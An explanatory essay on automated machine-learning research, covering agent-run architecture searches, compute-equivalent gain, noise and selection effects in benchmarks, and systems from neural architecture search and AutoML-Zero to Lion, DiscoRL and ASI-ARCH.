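In *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, Li (2026) tested whether AI agents search among architectures or only tune settings. Two agents, one running on Claude Opus and the other on Gemini 2.5 Pro, spent 27 days improving a detector that decides whether a dashcam video shows a collision or near-miss. In each round, an agent read a leaderboard, a summary of recent failures and a set of rules, and proposed three to five experiments. An automatic tuner added variations on the promising ones. The system completed 10,469 experiments, most lasting three to ten minutes.

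Each detector had three main parts. The backbone, a large network that someone else had already trained, turned every video frame into a list of numbers, and its weights stayed frozen. A much smaller encoder read these lists in order, and a pooling step merged its output for the final decision. There were six backbones, five encoders and four pooling methods to choose from, which gave 120 possible architectures. Options for the loss, batch size, training schedule, clip length and training time raised the total to 108,000 combinations, each with further continuous settings.

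The best detector combined V-JEPA 2, a backbone trained on video, with Zipformer, an encoder designed for speech recognition. It scored 0.9245 for average precision, a measure between 0 and 1 of how well it ranks real incidents above harmless clips.

To separate the effects of architecture and settings, Li grouped the experiments by backbone and encoder and analysed the variance of their scores, comparing the differences between group averages with the spread inside each group. Suppose that two runs of one architecture score 0.60 and 0.62, and two runs of another score 0.90 and 0.92. The difference between the architectures then accounts for more than 99% of the variance. In Li's main analysis of 838 experiments run after a series of bug fixes, architecture accounted for 94% of the variance and settings for the other 6%.

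The 94% share fell to 50% when Li took just ten experiments from each of 11 groups, so that the popular combinations no longer dominated. Most of the effect came from the choice of backbone, the pretrained network an experiment started from. Among the 2,039 experiments that used V-JEPA 2, the choice of encoder explained only 3.5% of the variance. People had designed and trained all of the backbones.

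A more basic problem is that the variance doesn't show what the agents were doing. In the example with four runs, architecture would account for over 99% of the variance whether an agent had chosen the runs or they had been picked at random. The share measures how much architecture matters among the designs tried, so adding one terrible architecture would raise it even if the agents behaved no differently.

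Other parts of the study bear more directly on the question. The agents moved between architectures much faster than between training settings, and four of the five best results came straight from their proposals rather than from the automatic tuner. But the rules in their instructions required at least one idea per round without V-JEPA 2 and one without Zipformer, so some of this variety was compulsory. After 50 experiments, the agents' best score was 0.985, compared with 0.965 for random choices from the menu. (Both figures are higher than the 0.9245 that Li gives as the best of the whole campaign, so the comparison deserves some caution.)

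On balance, the agents searched architectures, mostly by swapping known blocks within a predefined set. At least once they went outside the original search space, when they proposed joining the outputs of three backbones. That idea passes the search-space test, but it only recombines existing components, and the best of more than 50 variants reached only tenth place.

People also had to repair the experiment. For part of the campaign, the software ignored the agents' choice of loss and used the same pooling method whatever they asked for. A fault in the data splits contaminated the evaluation of 8,730 experiments. The agents could often fix a program that crashed, but they didn't notice when a program ran without crashing but did the wrong thing. Over three days of human debugging, the best score rose from 0.848 to 0.9245. Li attributes most of the full campaign's progress to such fixes.

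Results from a single narrow vision task are hard to generalise. Li also tried a second collision dataset, from FedEx vehicles, where a different backbone performed best and architecture explained 75% of the variance. That check used only 31 experiments, chosen at random, so it adds no evidence about agents. Training a language model from scratch also has no obvious equivalent to choosing between a video backbone and an image backbone. Li mentions an earlier benchmark, MLGym, on which leading models mostly tuned settings, and accepts that the result needs repeating on tasks such as language.

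### Compute-equivalent gain

Compute-equivalent gain is a more general measure than average precision on dashcam clips, which can't be used to compare a new encoder with a new learning rule for language models. It is how many times more computation the old design would need to match the new one. Gundlach and colleagues, who credit the idea to earlier work by Davidson and colleagues (2023), define it as a function f(C). If the old design reaches some level of performance with computation C, the new one reaches it with C / f(C). A gain of 2 means the new design reaches the same performance with half the computation.

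The loss of a language model measures how badly it predicts text, and it usually falls along a smooth curve as computation increases. In the simplest case the curve is

L = k × C^(−b)

where k and b are constants. Suppose that a new design has a loss 1% lower than the old one after the same amount of training. To catch up, the old design would need C to rise by a factor of 0.99^(−1/b). If b is 0.05, that is about 1.22 times the computation, and if b is 0.1, about 1.11 times. A 1% improvement may look trivial, but it can be worth a tenth or a fifth of a very large training bill. The conversion also magnifies mistakes, because an error of 1% in measuring the loss changes the estimated gain by the same factor.

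Even a perfect model could not predict text with certainty, so the loss has a floor, and only the part above it follows the curve. Gundlach and colleagues put the floor at 1.9 in their experiments and found a b of about 0.093 for the rest. If a model's total loss is 3.0, a reduction of 1% is 0.03, which is 2.7% of the 1.1 above the floor. With b at 0.1, the improvement is then worth about 1.32 times the computation, not 1.11. A reported percentage gain means little unless the researchers say whether it refers to the total loss or only the part above the floor.

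The gains from separate improvements may not multiply when combined. When Gundlach and colleagues measured a set of improvements one at a time, the results implied a combined 21.7-fold gain over an older kind of network, but the actual combination gave a 7.9-fold gain. So if an AI system found ten improvements of 10% each, we could not assume a combined gain of 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6-fold.

The measured improvement also depends on which old design is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers that use a mixture of experts, in which only part of the network processes each word. The series appears to improve by about 63% a year when compared with pre-transformer networks, because its advantage over them grows with size. Its advantage over ordinary transformers is twofold every year, so the rate of progress by that comparison is zero. For AI 2.0,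 the useful baseline is AI 1.0, or the best design people have at the time.

### Why small tests mislead

Researchers usually test new designs on small models first because these take less compute to train. This works well if the compute-equivalent gain is the same at every size, which happens when both designs' loss curves have the same exponent. If the old design's exponent is a and the new one's is b, the gain is proportional to C^(1 − a/b), where C is the old design's training compute.

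If an old design has an exponent of 0.08 and a new one has 0.1, the gain grows as C^0.2, or about fourfold for every thousandfold increase in computation. A gain of 1.5 in a small test becomes 6 at a thousand times the computation. A new design that starts out worse than the old one, with a gain of 0.8, reaches 3.2, but a search based on small tests would have rejected it. If the exponents are swapped, a gain of 1.5 falls to about 0.27, so the new design needs nearly four times as much computation as the old one.

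Gundlach and colleagues found a difference of this sort between transformers and LSTMs, the recurrent networks that dominated language modelling before 2017. The LSTM needed 7.9 times the transformer's computation to reach an easy loss target and 29 times to reach a harder one. Extending the curves gives a gain of about 77-fold at 2017 budgets, and a 352-fold gain at 2023 budgets for the move from LSTMs to early transformers. When they removed several later refinements from a modern transformer, including newer activation functions and position markers, it became less efficient but the exponent barely changed.

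Improvements made between 2012 and 2023 could together account for a 3,360-fold gain at the typical computing budgets of notable models. Two changes, the move to transformers and a better balance between network size and the amount of training text, make up 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. For small models, the total gain from all the improvements is less than 100-fold.

The large figures are extrapolations from experiments whose biggest transformer had 29 million weights, while large language models have billions. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better tuning might improve the LSTM's curve. When they varied the gap between the exponents by 25% in either direction, the two changes still accounted for most of the gain, but the exact multiples are much less certain.

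*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests an alternative explanation for the same result, that most gains may have appeared at large scale because budgets were growing and researchers looked for ideas that suited larger budgets. If so, a large workforce of AI researchers with little computing power could look for improvements that work in small models. Gundlach and colleagues' evidence can't rule this out because it covers only the improvements that people found.

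Earlier comparisons had cast doubt on small tests. Narang and colleagues rebuilt dozens of proposed changes to the transformer in one codebase, using models with about 223 million weights. Most did not meaningfully help. Those that did were mainly small changes, changes that made the model larger or slower, or ideas first developed in that codebase. The researchers asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the rebuilt versions, and all six who replied confirmed that the versions were correct.

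In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) then varied the size, training ten architectures with between 15 million and 40 billion weights. The best architecture changed with size. On a set of language-understanding tests, the machine-found Evolved Transformer beat the ordinary transformer at the two smallest sizes, by 57.1 to 56.9 and 66.2 to 65.3. It lost at the third size, by 70.5 to 74.0, and at the largest, by 78.3 to 81.5. *Scaling Laws Under the Microscope* (2022) similarly reports that EfficientNet, an image-recognition network produced by automated search, did not always scale well.

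Small tests did somewhat better in a more recent comparison. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, trained 19 modified transformers and an unmodified baseline with 1.2 billion weights each. Only two modifications, Softpick and a rearrangement called HybridNorm, had gains that remained significant after a strict statistical correction. At 3 billion weights, HybridNorm's training broke down in all three attempts. The seven other promising designs they tried at that size still beat the baseline, but their ranking changed, and Softpick dropped from first to sixth. The smaller test was therefore fairly good at finding changes that help but poor at ranking them. However, the comparison covered only a 2.5-fold increase in size, and frontier models are far larger.

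Zhao and colleagues also found that loss can be a misleading way to judge a design. One modification replaces softmax with a function that scores each word separately. Its loss was just 2.4% above the baseline's, a gap that about 27% more computation would close under the simple formula with b at 0.1. But its average accuracy on 12 downstream tests was 16 percentage points lower than the baseline's. An automated search based on loss alone would rate the design only slightly worse and could easily carry its flaw into the next generation.

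### Selection by luck

Two training runs of the same design rarely get the same score, because the starting weights and the order of the data are random. A search that tries many candidates and keeps the highest-scoring ones therefore tends to keep designs that had lucky training runs.

Suppose a system writes 1,000 new designs, all as good as the old one, and tests each once. Every design has a true score of 60, and each measurement has a standard error of 0.5 points. If the errors are normally distributed, the highest of the 1,000 results will be on average 3.24 standard errors above the true score. The winner will therefore appear about 1.6 points better than the old design, even though it is no better. With 10 candidates the apparent gain would be about 0.8 points, and with 10,000 about 1.9.

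Chance can also hide a real improvement. If one of the 1,000 designs is truly a full point better than the rest, it will come first only about one time in eight, because one of the others will usually score higher by luck.

The noise in serious experiments is often smaller than this, but so are the gains. Zhao and colleagues trained their baseline three times with different random seeds (the numbers that determine the random choices) and found a standard deviation of about 0.2 points. With that much noise, the best of 1,000 equally good designs would appear to gain nearly 0.7 points, roughly the gain they measured for HybridNorm. They tested only 19 modifications, but if none had any effect and each had a 5% chance of looking significant, the chance of at least one false success would still be 1 − 0.95¹⁹, or about 62%. They correct for this statistically by requiring stronger evidence for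 each design as the number of designs grows.

Researchers can remove the luck of training by retraining the winning design with new random seeds and ignoring the score that made it the winner. In the example with 1,000 equal designs, the new scores will average 60, and the apparent gain of 1.6 points will disappear. Averaging four new runs reduces the standard error from 0.5 to 0.25, so a true gain of one point would stand out clearly. The old design needs new runs too, or luck in its original score will distort the comparison.

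Another kind of luck arises when a design happens to suit the particular questions or videos that the search used for scoring. Rerunning the design on the same material won't reveal this, so researchers need test data that had no influence on the search. Li's agents selected designs using only 177 validation videos. The designs' rankings on those videos had a correlation of about 0.7 with their rankings on separate test videos, so the order changed noticeably.

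A held-out test alone cannot support a claim about architecture. A trained network may do very well on new data because it had a lucky start. That network is still useful, but training the same design again may produce ordinary results. Researchers therefore need both new training runs and new data, and they must not use them to pick another winner. If they retest the best 50 of the 1,000 equal designs once each and report the new leader, its score will again overstate its true performance by about 1.1 points.

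Self-play can be less strict about this. AlphaGo Zero's 400-game test would have promoted a network of exactly equal strength about one time in fifty. Such a mistake did little harm, since the promoted network was no weaker and the next challenger played a fresh set of games. Checking a new architecture at large scale takes several complete training runs, which could limit how quickly a redesign loop grows.

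## Automated search inside a space that people drew

Researchers had programs that searched for better neural networks, a technique called neural architecture search, years before language models could write useful code. In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, Li and Talwalkar (2019) divide any such search into a search space, a method for choosing which designs in it to try, and an evaluator, which usually trains each network and measures its accuracy on data kept out of training.

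This kind of search could improve the six-weight rent network. A designer might allow one to ten hidden units, with or without a constant term, and two ways of treating negative sums, which makes 40 designs. A program then trains some or all of them on part of the list of flats and keeps the one with the lowest error on the rest. It would probably add the constant term, which adjusting the weights could not supply. But it would never produce a network that compares each flat with its neighbours, because none of the 40 designs does that.

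### A network that describes other networks

A network's structure can be written as a list of choices, and a second network can learn to write the list. Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, called the second network the controller. Their main test used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each layer, the controller chose the height and width of the filters (small pattern detectors), each from 1, 3, 5 and 7, the number of filters from four options, and which earlier layers to take input from. Even ignoring the choice of inputs, these options allow 64¹⁵, or about 10²⁷, different 15-layer networks.

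A separate program built each network and trained it for 50 passes through 45,000 images. Its accuracy on another 5,000 images, cubed to stretch the differences between good networks, became the reward R. The controller's weights θ then changed in proportion to

(R − b) × Σ ∇ log P(choice | earlier choices)

where b is a running average of earlier results and the sum covers every choice in the description. If a network does better than average, the controller becomes more likely to repeat all the choices behind it, and after a poor result it becomes less likely to repeat them. The rule can't tell which choices deserved the credit. One silly layer in a good network gets reinforced with the rest, and only many trials even this out.

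Zoph and Le's controller tried 12,800 networks, training 800 at a time on 800 graphics processors (GPUs). According to a survey, *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), the work took two weeks and started the modern revival of the field. The best network misclassified 4.47% of the test images. Zoph and Le then added 40 filters to every layer by hand, which reduced the error to 3.65%. The closest human design, a DenseNet, had an error of 3.74%, and a newer DenseNet had 3.46%. With this manual change, the search had matched human designers. People had also fixed the positions of the layers that shrink the image.

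The same method designed a recurrent cell for predicting text. On Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, the cell reached a perplexity of 62.4, compared with 66.0 for the best earlier model. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. The cell's first few steps resembled the LSTM, a human design from 1997. Google added the cell to its TensorFlow software. An LSTM with better training methods later reached 57.3 with less than half as many weights, according to Li and Talwalkar.

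The controller gets better at designing during the search. But it designs image classifiers and recurrent cells, and nobody used the results to build a better controller, so the controller stopped improving when the search ended.

### Evolution and DARTS

To reduce the problem, later searches designed only a small module, called a cell, and stacked copies of it in a pattern that people had chosen. Real, Aggarwal and colleagues evolved such cells in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (2018). Their program starts by training 100 random designs. In each cycle, it draws 25 at random, copies the most accurate and usually makes one small change to the copy, either replacing an operation with another from a list of eight or changing an operation's input. It then trains the new network, adds it to the population and removes the oldest one, regardless of accuracy.

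Removing the oldest network limits the effect of lucky training runs. Otherwise, a mediocre design that scored well by chance would stay in the population and keep producing offspring. With removal by age, it soon disappears, and its features survive only if its descendants also score well when trained.

Real and colleagues used evolution to search through 20,000 small networks on CIFAR-10, which took about seven days on 450 GPUs, and then enlarged the best ones by hand. The largest version, AmoebaNet-A, classified 83.9% of images correctly on ImageNet, a much harder test with 1,000 classes. This was a record at the time, and they describe it as the first evolved image classifier to surpass human designs. They also ran evolution, a learned controller and random search five times each in the same space. Evolution improved fastest early on, the controller eventually reached similar accuracy,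 and both beat random search.

Evolution and the controller both learn only how well a finished design did. Neither gets any indication of which way to change it. Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, made the choice of operation continuous so that gradient descent could supply that direction. Instead of picking one operation for a connection in the cell, DARTS runs all the candidates and blends their outputs:

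ō(x) = Σₒ [exp(αₒ) / Σₒ′ exp(αₒ′)] × o(x)

Here x is the input, o is one of the candidate operations, and αₒ is an adjustable number for that operation. The part in brackets is the operation's share of the blend, calculated with the same softmax as in the transformer, so adjusting the α's shifts the blend gradually from one operation to another. Suppose a connection has two candidates, a convolution that outputs 4 and a pooling operation that outputs 2. If both α's are 0, each gets half the weight and the connection passes on 3. If the convolution's α rises to 1 and the pooling operation's falls to −1, the shares become 0.88 and 0.12, and the connection passes on about 3.76.

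DARTS trains the ordinary weights w on one half of the data and the α's on the other. In full, it looks for the α that minimises

L_val(w\*(α), α), where w\*(α) minimises L_train(w, α)

L_train and L_val are the losses on the two halves. Finding w\* exactly would take a full training run for every small change in α, so DARTS uses the weights after one more training step, w − ξ∇L_train(w, α), where ξ is the step size. When Liu and colleagues trained w and α together on all the data instead of splitting it, the resulting cell had an error of 3.56% on CIFAR-10, worse than their random-search baseline.

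At the end of the search, DARTS keeps the operations with the largest shares, discards the weights and trains the resulting network from scratch. That network had an error of 2.76%, and the search took four GPU-days. An earlier controller-based search reached a slightly lower error of 2.65% but took 2,000 GPU-days, and an evolutionary search reached 2.55% in 3,150. One weakness of DARTS is that the search trains a blend of operations, and a good blend doesn't guarantee a good network after the operations with smaller shares are removed.

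DARTS represents part of the architecture as a set of numbers that gradient descent adjusts alongside the weights. People still chose the operations, the number of nodes in a cell and how the cells stack. The space contains around 10¹⁸ designs, but all are convolutional networks of much the same shape.

### How close random search came

Random search draws designs at random, evaluates them and keeps the best. Liu and colleagues had tried it with 24 designs and got an error of 3.29%. They called this competitive and took it as a sign of how much the design of the search space matters. Li and Talwalkar gave random search a budget closer to that of DARTS. By stopping weak candidates early, they were able to try more than 700 designs and reached an error of 3.03%.

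They then added weight sharing, in which one large network contains every option in the search space. Each training step activates a randomly chosen design and updates only the weights that design uses. Afterwards, the program can score thousands of designs without training each one separately. Random search with weight sharing reached an average error of 2.85% on CIFAR-10, compared with 2.76% for DARTS. On Penn Treebank, its perplexity was 55.5, compared with 55.7 for DARTS.

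The narrow win on text was partly luck. Repeating that search with new random seeds gave 56.5, and six runs on CIFAR-10 averaged 2.92% error. The methods differed by about as much as two runs of the same method. Few papers had included enough detail to show this, and Li and Talwalkar could not exactly reproduce any of the 12 recent conference papers they checked.

An even simpler baseline is random sampling, which takes one design at random and does no searching (*Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search*, 2019). In *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard* (2019), Yang, Esperança and Carlucci compared eight search methods with random sampling on five image datasets. In 13 of the 40 comparisons, the designs found by search did worse on average than random ones.

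Yang and colleagues also fully trained 214 random designs from the DARTS space. The worst classified 96.18% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, the best 97.56%, and the average was 97.03%. DARTS's published error rate corresponds to 97.24% accuracy, less than one standard deviation above that average. The choice of training techniques, such as hiding part of each image or training for longer, changed accuracy by more than 3 points, while the largest gain from search on CIFAR-10 was 0.69 points. Using a deliberately crude set of operations lowered the average by only 0.18 points.

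These results suggest that most of the accuracy came from the people who drew the space and wrote the training procedure. Random search does well where good designs are common. If one design in 20 is good enough, 60 random tries will find one about 95% of the time, so a cleverer method can do only slightly better. Good designs were common in the DARTS space because experts had filled it with parts and layouts they already knew worked.

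The main reply came from Google. In *Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?*, Bender, Liu and colleagues (2020) pointed out that most of the negative results used small datasets, and sometimes very restricted search spaces. They tested a search program called TuNAS on ImageNet, looking for networks fast enough to run on a phone. The figures below are percentages of images classified correctly.

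| Search space | Possible designs | One random design (average) | Best of 250 random designs | TuNAS | Known good network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProxylessNAS | 10²¹ | 74.1 | 75.6 | 76.3 | 76.2 |
| ProxylessNAS, enlarged | 10²⁸ | 72.1 | 74.8 | 76.4 | 76.2 |
| Similar to MobileNetV3 | 10⁴³ | 71.7 | 74.9 | 76.6 | 76.5 |

A TuNAS run takes about as much compute as trying 15 to 30 random designs, so picking the best of 250 used roughly ten times as much and still gave a worse result. The first two rows compare a smaller search space with an enlarged one. In the smaller space, people had set the width of each layer by hand, following the results of an earlier search, while the enlarged space left the widths open. The average random design scored two points lower in the enlarged space, but TuNAS did just as well, so it had found for itself good widths, which people previously had to supply.

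This contradicts the claim that search methods do nothing. They are worth using when the space is large and people haven't already filtered out the bad designs. But the last two columns differ by only 0.1 or 0.2 points, so TuNAS mostly matched the quality of networks that were already known. *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (2026) also reports that random search with a fixed budget often matches or beats more structured methods, because performance tends to depend on only a few of the choices.

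Recent work relies less on people to define the search space. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (Jeong, Kim and Kim, 2026), a language model defines the space and a conventional search program explores it. *EvoTreeNAD* (Yu, Jiu and colleagues, 2026) uses no hand-specified space, though the task, data and evaluator remain fixed.

### Building from arithmetic

A search can also escape human designs by starting from much smaller pieces. Real, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *AutoML-Zero*, gave an evolutionary search 65 operations of the sort people learn by the end of high school, such as multiplying a number by a vector. They left out derivatives and every concept from machine learning. Each candidate was a short program with three functions. Setup prepares the memory, Predict produces an answer, and Learn runs after the program has seen the correct one. A simple learning program in this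 language looks like this:

- Setup: s3 = 0.01
- Predict: s1 = dot(v0, v1)
- Learn: s2 = s0 − s1; s2 = s3 × s2; v2 = s2 × v0; v1 = v1 + v2

The inputs are in v0, the correct answer is in s0, and the prediction goes in s1. The vector v1 holds the weights, which start at zero. Predict multiplies each input by its weight and adds up the results. Learn measures the error, scales it down, and moves each weight in proportion to its input. This is gradient descent for a linear model, although the list of operations doesn't include gradients.

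Evolution began with empty programs. It inserted and removed instructions, changed their arguments, and occasionally rewrote a whole function at random. Randomly generated programs almost never learn anything. Even for a trivial task, only about one in 10¹² may be any good, so a processor core testing 10,000 a second would need around three years to find one by chance. Random search failed, as one would expect in a space that experts had not filtered, but evolution got much further because it could build on partial successes.

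The search rediscovered a two-layer neural network trained by gradient descent. It then produced algorithms that beat such a network on simplified image tasks, using techniques researchers already knew, including multiplying inputs together, normalising gradients and averaging weights over time. When data was scarce, it produced something like dropout, a standard method that adds noise to prevent memorisation. When training had to be fast, it produced algorithms that shrink the step size as training proceeds.

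People had still fixed the three functions, the order in which they run, the tasks and the score. Real and colleagues called their results preliminary, and practitioners had little reason to adopt programs that worked on tiny images and reinvented familiar methods. Even so, AutoML-Zero is good evidence that a search can arrive at a neural network without having neural networks among its parts. With that freedom, however, the search took years of computing to recover ideas found in any textbook.

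Two later projects used small pieces but started from designs that already worked. *Primer* (2021) searched for more efficient transformers. Its most effective change was to square the output of max(0, x), the rule used by the hidden units of the rent network, so an input of 3 gives 9 instead of 3. The other main change added a small convolution after each query, key and value calculation to mix the numbers at three adjacent positions in the text. Other researchers had already put similar convolutions into transformers, but Primer's developers knew of no earlier design that put them there.

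In Primer's tests, squaring also beat gated units, a popular alternative in which one set of numbers controls how much of another gets through. Nvidia used squared units in its Nemotron-4 language models, but most other large open models have kept gated units.

Lion, an optimiser, is a machine-found replacement for Adam. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*. They evolved short programs, starting from a version of Adam, tested the promising ones on larger tasks, and simplified the winner by hand. In its usual form, Lion makes three calculations at each step:

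c = 0.9m + 0.1g

w ← w − η × (sign(c) + λw)

m ← 0.99m + 0.01g

For each weight w, g is the current gradient and m is a running average of past gradients. The step size is η, and λ pulls weights towards zero. The sign function keeps only the direction of c, so apart from that pull, every weight moves by the same amount whether its gradient is large or small. Lion uses less memory than Adam because it stores one running average for each weight instead of two.

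Researchers had tried sign-based learning rules before Lion. Less familiar was Lion's use of one mixture of old and new gradients to choose the direction and another to update the average. Chen and colleagues reported large reductions in computation on some image tasks and results similar to or better than Adam's on language. Google used Lion in a production system for search advertising, but Adam remained standard for language models. Of the designs found by searches from 2016 to 2023, Lion and Primer's squared units came closest to everyday use in large models, and each changes a line or two of a human design.

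### DiscoRL

DiscoRL extended the search for learning rules to the rule by which an agent learns from rewards. The method comes from *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*, a 2025 *Nature* paper by Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind. In AlphaGo Zero, people decided what the network should learn from each position, whereas DiscoRL leaves much of that decision to a second network, called the meta-network.

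It has an inner loop and an outer loop. In the inner loop, many agents each play their own game. At each step, an agent outputs a policy (a probability for each action) and two lists of numbers with no assigned meaning. The meta-network takes as input a stretch of the agent's experience, including these outputs and the rewards that followed, and sets targets for the policy and both lists. Gradient descent then moves the agent's outputs towards the targets. Each agent also learns two predictions whose meanings were chosen by people, one of which estimates how much reward an action will lead to.

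The outer loop adjusts the meta-network's weights so that the agents get more reward after learning from the network's targets. For example, an agent might have a single weight, θ, which starts at 0 and moves a tenth of the way towards a target η at each update. After one update, θ is 0.1η. If the agent's reward rises by 2 for each unit of θ, raising the target by 1 raises the reward by 0.2, so the outer loop raises the target. DiscoRL makes the same calculation for all the meta-network's weights, through a series of agent updates and across many games. It also restarts the agents from time to time, so the rule has to work for new agents as well as trained ones.

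The first version of the rule, Disco57, was developed using 57 Atari games. New agents trained with it scored higher on those games than agents trained with any published rule, including MuZero's. Its results on games not used to develop it are better evidence that it works in general. It beat published methods on ProcGen, a set of 16 such games with randomly generated levels. On NetHack, a complicated dungeon game, its score would have placed third in a 2021 competition with more than 40 teams, without the game-specific help that other entrants used.

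Only the learning rule carried over to new games, so the agents started each one with untrained weights and had to practise. A second version of the rule, Disco103, was discovered in 103 environments and did better than Disco57 on most tests outside Atari, while a rule discovered in simple grid worlds did much worse on Atari. The variety and difficulty of the training games therefore seem to limit what the outer loop can find. All the tests were games with a built-in score, so they don't show whether a rule found this way would help to train a language model.

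Oh and colleagues also found that some of the numbers with no assigned meaning rose before a large reward or a change in the agent's policy. These numbers seem to carry information that ordinary estimates of future reward miss. The meta-network also used later predictions to set targets for earlier moments, a technique called bootstrapping that human designers had used for decades. The meta-network's structure made bootstrapping possible, but nobody had programmed it in.

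People still fixed the games and their scores, the architecture of the agents, the form of their outputs, the measure of distance from a target, and the design of the meta-network. They also wrote the outer loop's learning rule, which stayed the same throughout.

DiscoRL therefore falls somewhere between self-play and redesign. Its outer loop only adjusts weights, as AlphaGo Zero's training does, but those weights define the learning rule for other agents, so adjusting them changes part of those agents' design. The agents themselves, like AlphaGo Zero, can only play their games and cannot propose a better meta-network.

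## Language models that write new architectures

A language model can propose a new network by writing the program that defines it. Most architecture searches from 2016 to 2023 chose parts from a list, so people had already made every part of every candidate. A program can include an operation that wasn't on those lists, or connect the parts of a layer in a way that those searches didn't allow.

Freely written programs, however, often fail. Any choice from a well-made menu of parts gives a network that at least trains, while new code may crash, run far too slowly or get a misleadingly good score. For example, a language model learns by predicting the next word, and a small coding mistake can let the network see that word beforehand, which produces an excellent loss but a useless model. Instead of listing parts, the people who build these systems therefore specify the interface that new code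 has to fit, the checks it has to pass and the test that scores it. They also decide how much of the network can be rewritten. In *A Multi-Agent LLM System for Automated Tuning of Specialized Neural Network Models*, Moloshnikov, Kunitsyn and colleagues (2026) let agents rewrite only chosen blocks, while other systems allow changes to the whole program.

### How ASI-ARCH makes and scores a design

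Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, describe ASI-ARCH, a group of language models that looks for better forms of linear attention. With ordinary attention, a text twice as long needs about four times as many comparisons between words. Linear attention avoids this by keeping a memory of fixed size and updating it after each word. ASI-ARCH started from a human design called DeltaNet, whose memory S is a grid of numbers that links keys to values:

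S ← S + β (v − S k) kᵀ

Here k and v are the new word's key and value, S k is what the memory currently returns for that key, and β sets the size of the correction. For a key of length one, if the memory returns 2, the new value is 5, and β is 0.5, then the memory will return 3.5 after the correction.

One round goes as follows:

1. Proposal. A model receives one of the ten best designs so far, four others from the top 50, and three relevant notes from a library that summarises about 100 research papers. It writes the code for a new design together with the reasoning behind it.
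2. Checks. Another model compares the reasoning with the five most similar earlier proposals and rejects superficial variants. Further checks look for slow code and for leaks of future words.
3. Training. The system trains a network with 20 million weights on a billion tokens (words or pieces of words). If the code crashes, a debugging agent receives the error log and repairs it.
4. Analysis. A model compares the result with those of closely related designs and records what each change seems to have done.
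5. Memory. The result and the analysis go into a store that later proposals draw on.

The fitness of a design, which decides whether it becomes a parent, is an average of three scores:

fitness = ⅓ × [σ(loss improvement) + σ(benchmark improvement) + judge]

The function σ converts any improvement over DeltaNet into a number between 0 and 1, with 0.5 for no improvement. The judge, a language model, rates complexity, efficiency, elegance and novelty from 1 to 10, and the system rescales the rating to run from 0 to 1. DeltaNet counts as a 5 and Gated DeltaNet, a later human design, as a 10. A new design that equals DeltaNet on loss and benchmarks has a fitness of 0.48 if the judge gives it a 5, and 0.59 if the judge gives it an 8.

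After about 900 experiments, σ had flattened so much that better losses and benchmark results barely raised the fitness, and the judge's ratings counted for more. Xu and colleagues intended this, to keep the search from optimizing a single number, and they cite the steady rise in the judge's ratings as a sign that it worked. But a search that selects for high ratings will tend to raise them whether or not the designs improve.

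The system also discards any design whose training loss is more than 10% below DeltaNet's, because such a large gain probably means a leak. This rule is sensible, but it would also discard a real breakthrough. On the simple loss curve with b at 0.1, lowering the loss by 10% takes about 2.9 times the computation, so ASI-ARCH could not have accepted a design whose gain was much larger than that.

### Five designs at 1.3 billion weights

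ASI-ARCH ran 1,773 experiments with models of 20 million weights, and 1,350 of the designs beat DeltaNet. Xu and colleagues retrained about 150 of them at 340 million weights and kept 105, which they call state of the art. A few of the 105 share a name and are much alike. They then trained five at 1.3 billion weights on 15 billion tokens. The project took about 20,000 GPU-hours.

The number of successful designs grew almost linearly with the number of experiments, and Xu and colleagues conclude that the search showed no sign of saturation. But they counted designs that passed a fixed threshold, and a search could keep finding those long after its best design had stopped improving.

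These are the average accuracies at 1.3 billion weights, in percent. The search had scored candidates on the eight development tests, and the other six tests were new.

| Model | Eight development tests | Six new tests | All 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 55.76 | 44.74 | 51.04 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 55.09 | 44.28 | 50.46 |
| Mamba2 | 56.47 | 44.61 | 51.38 |
| FusionGatedFIRNet, the best new design | 57.28 | 44.99 | 52.01 |
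| Average of the five new designs | 56.53 | 45.03 | 51.60 |

Xu and colleagues emphasise that their best design gained 0.97 points over DeltaNet, nearly three times the 0.34 points gained by Mamba2, the strongest human design in the comparison. This compares the best of five designs with a single human one. On average, the five designs beat Mamba2 by 0.22 points, and the weakest did worse than it.

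The five designs' average gain over DeltaNet was 0.77 points on the development tests but 0.29 on the new ones. FusionGatedFIRNet gained 1.52 and 0.25 points, respectively. The designs were therefore partly suited to the tests used to select them, though the gain on the new tests suggests that this doesn't explain all of the improvement. The pattern reverses against Mamba2, where nearly all of the five designs' average lead comes from the new tests. Such reversals are common when differences are small and noisy.

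Xu and colleagues report one score for each model at this size, without repeated training runs or error bars. Zhao and colleagues' repeated runs of a similar-sized model varied by about 0.2 points. With that much variation, the gap between two single runs would have a standard deviation of nearly 0.3. A gain of 0.97 would therefore be hard to explain by luck, but Mamba2's gain of 0.34 could easily be chance. Choosing the best of five equally good designs would add only about 0.2 points by chance.

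The noise here may be larger, though. Gated DeltaNet, which the judge treats as a perfect 10, finished below DeltaNet only because it did badly on two tests, BoolQ and QA4MRE. The QA4MRE scores move in steps of 0.83 points, as they would on a test with only 120 questions. Xu and colleagues repeated the search itself twice, for 120 results each time at 20 million weights. Fitness rose in much the same way in both runs, which is good evidence that the search is repeatable, but it doesn't show that a winning design would win again after retraining.

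The five new designs were also slower than DeltaNet and used more memory. DeltaNet processed 5,063 tokens a second in training and the new designs processed 3,426 to 4,168, so they took 1.2 to 1.5 times as long to train on the same text. They needed 16 to 23 gigabytes of memory, compared with about 11 for DeltaNet, and processed prompts at little more than half its speed.

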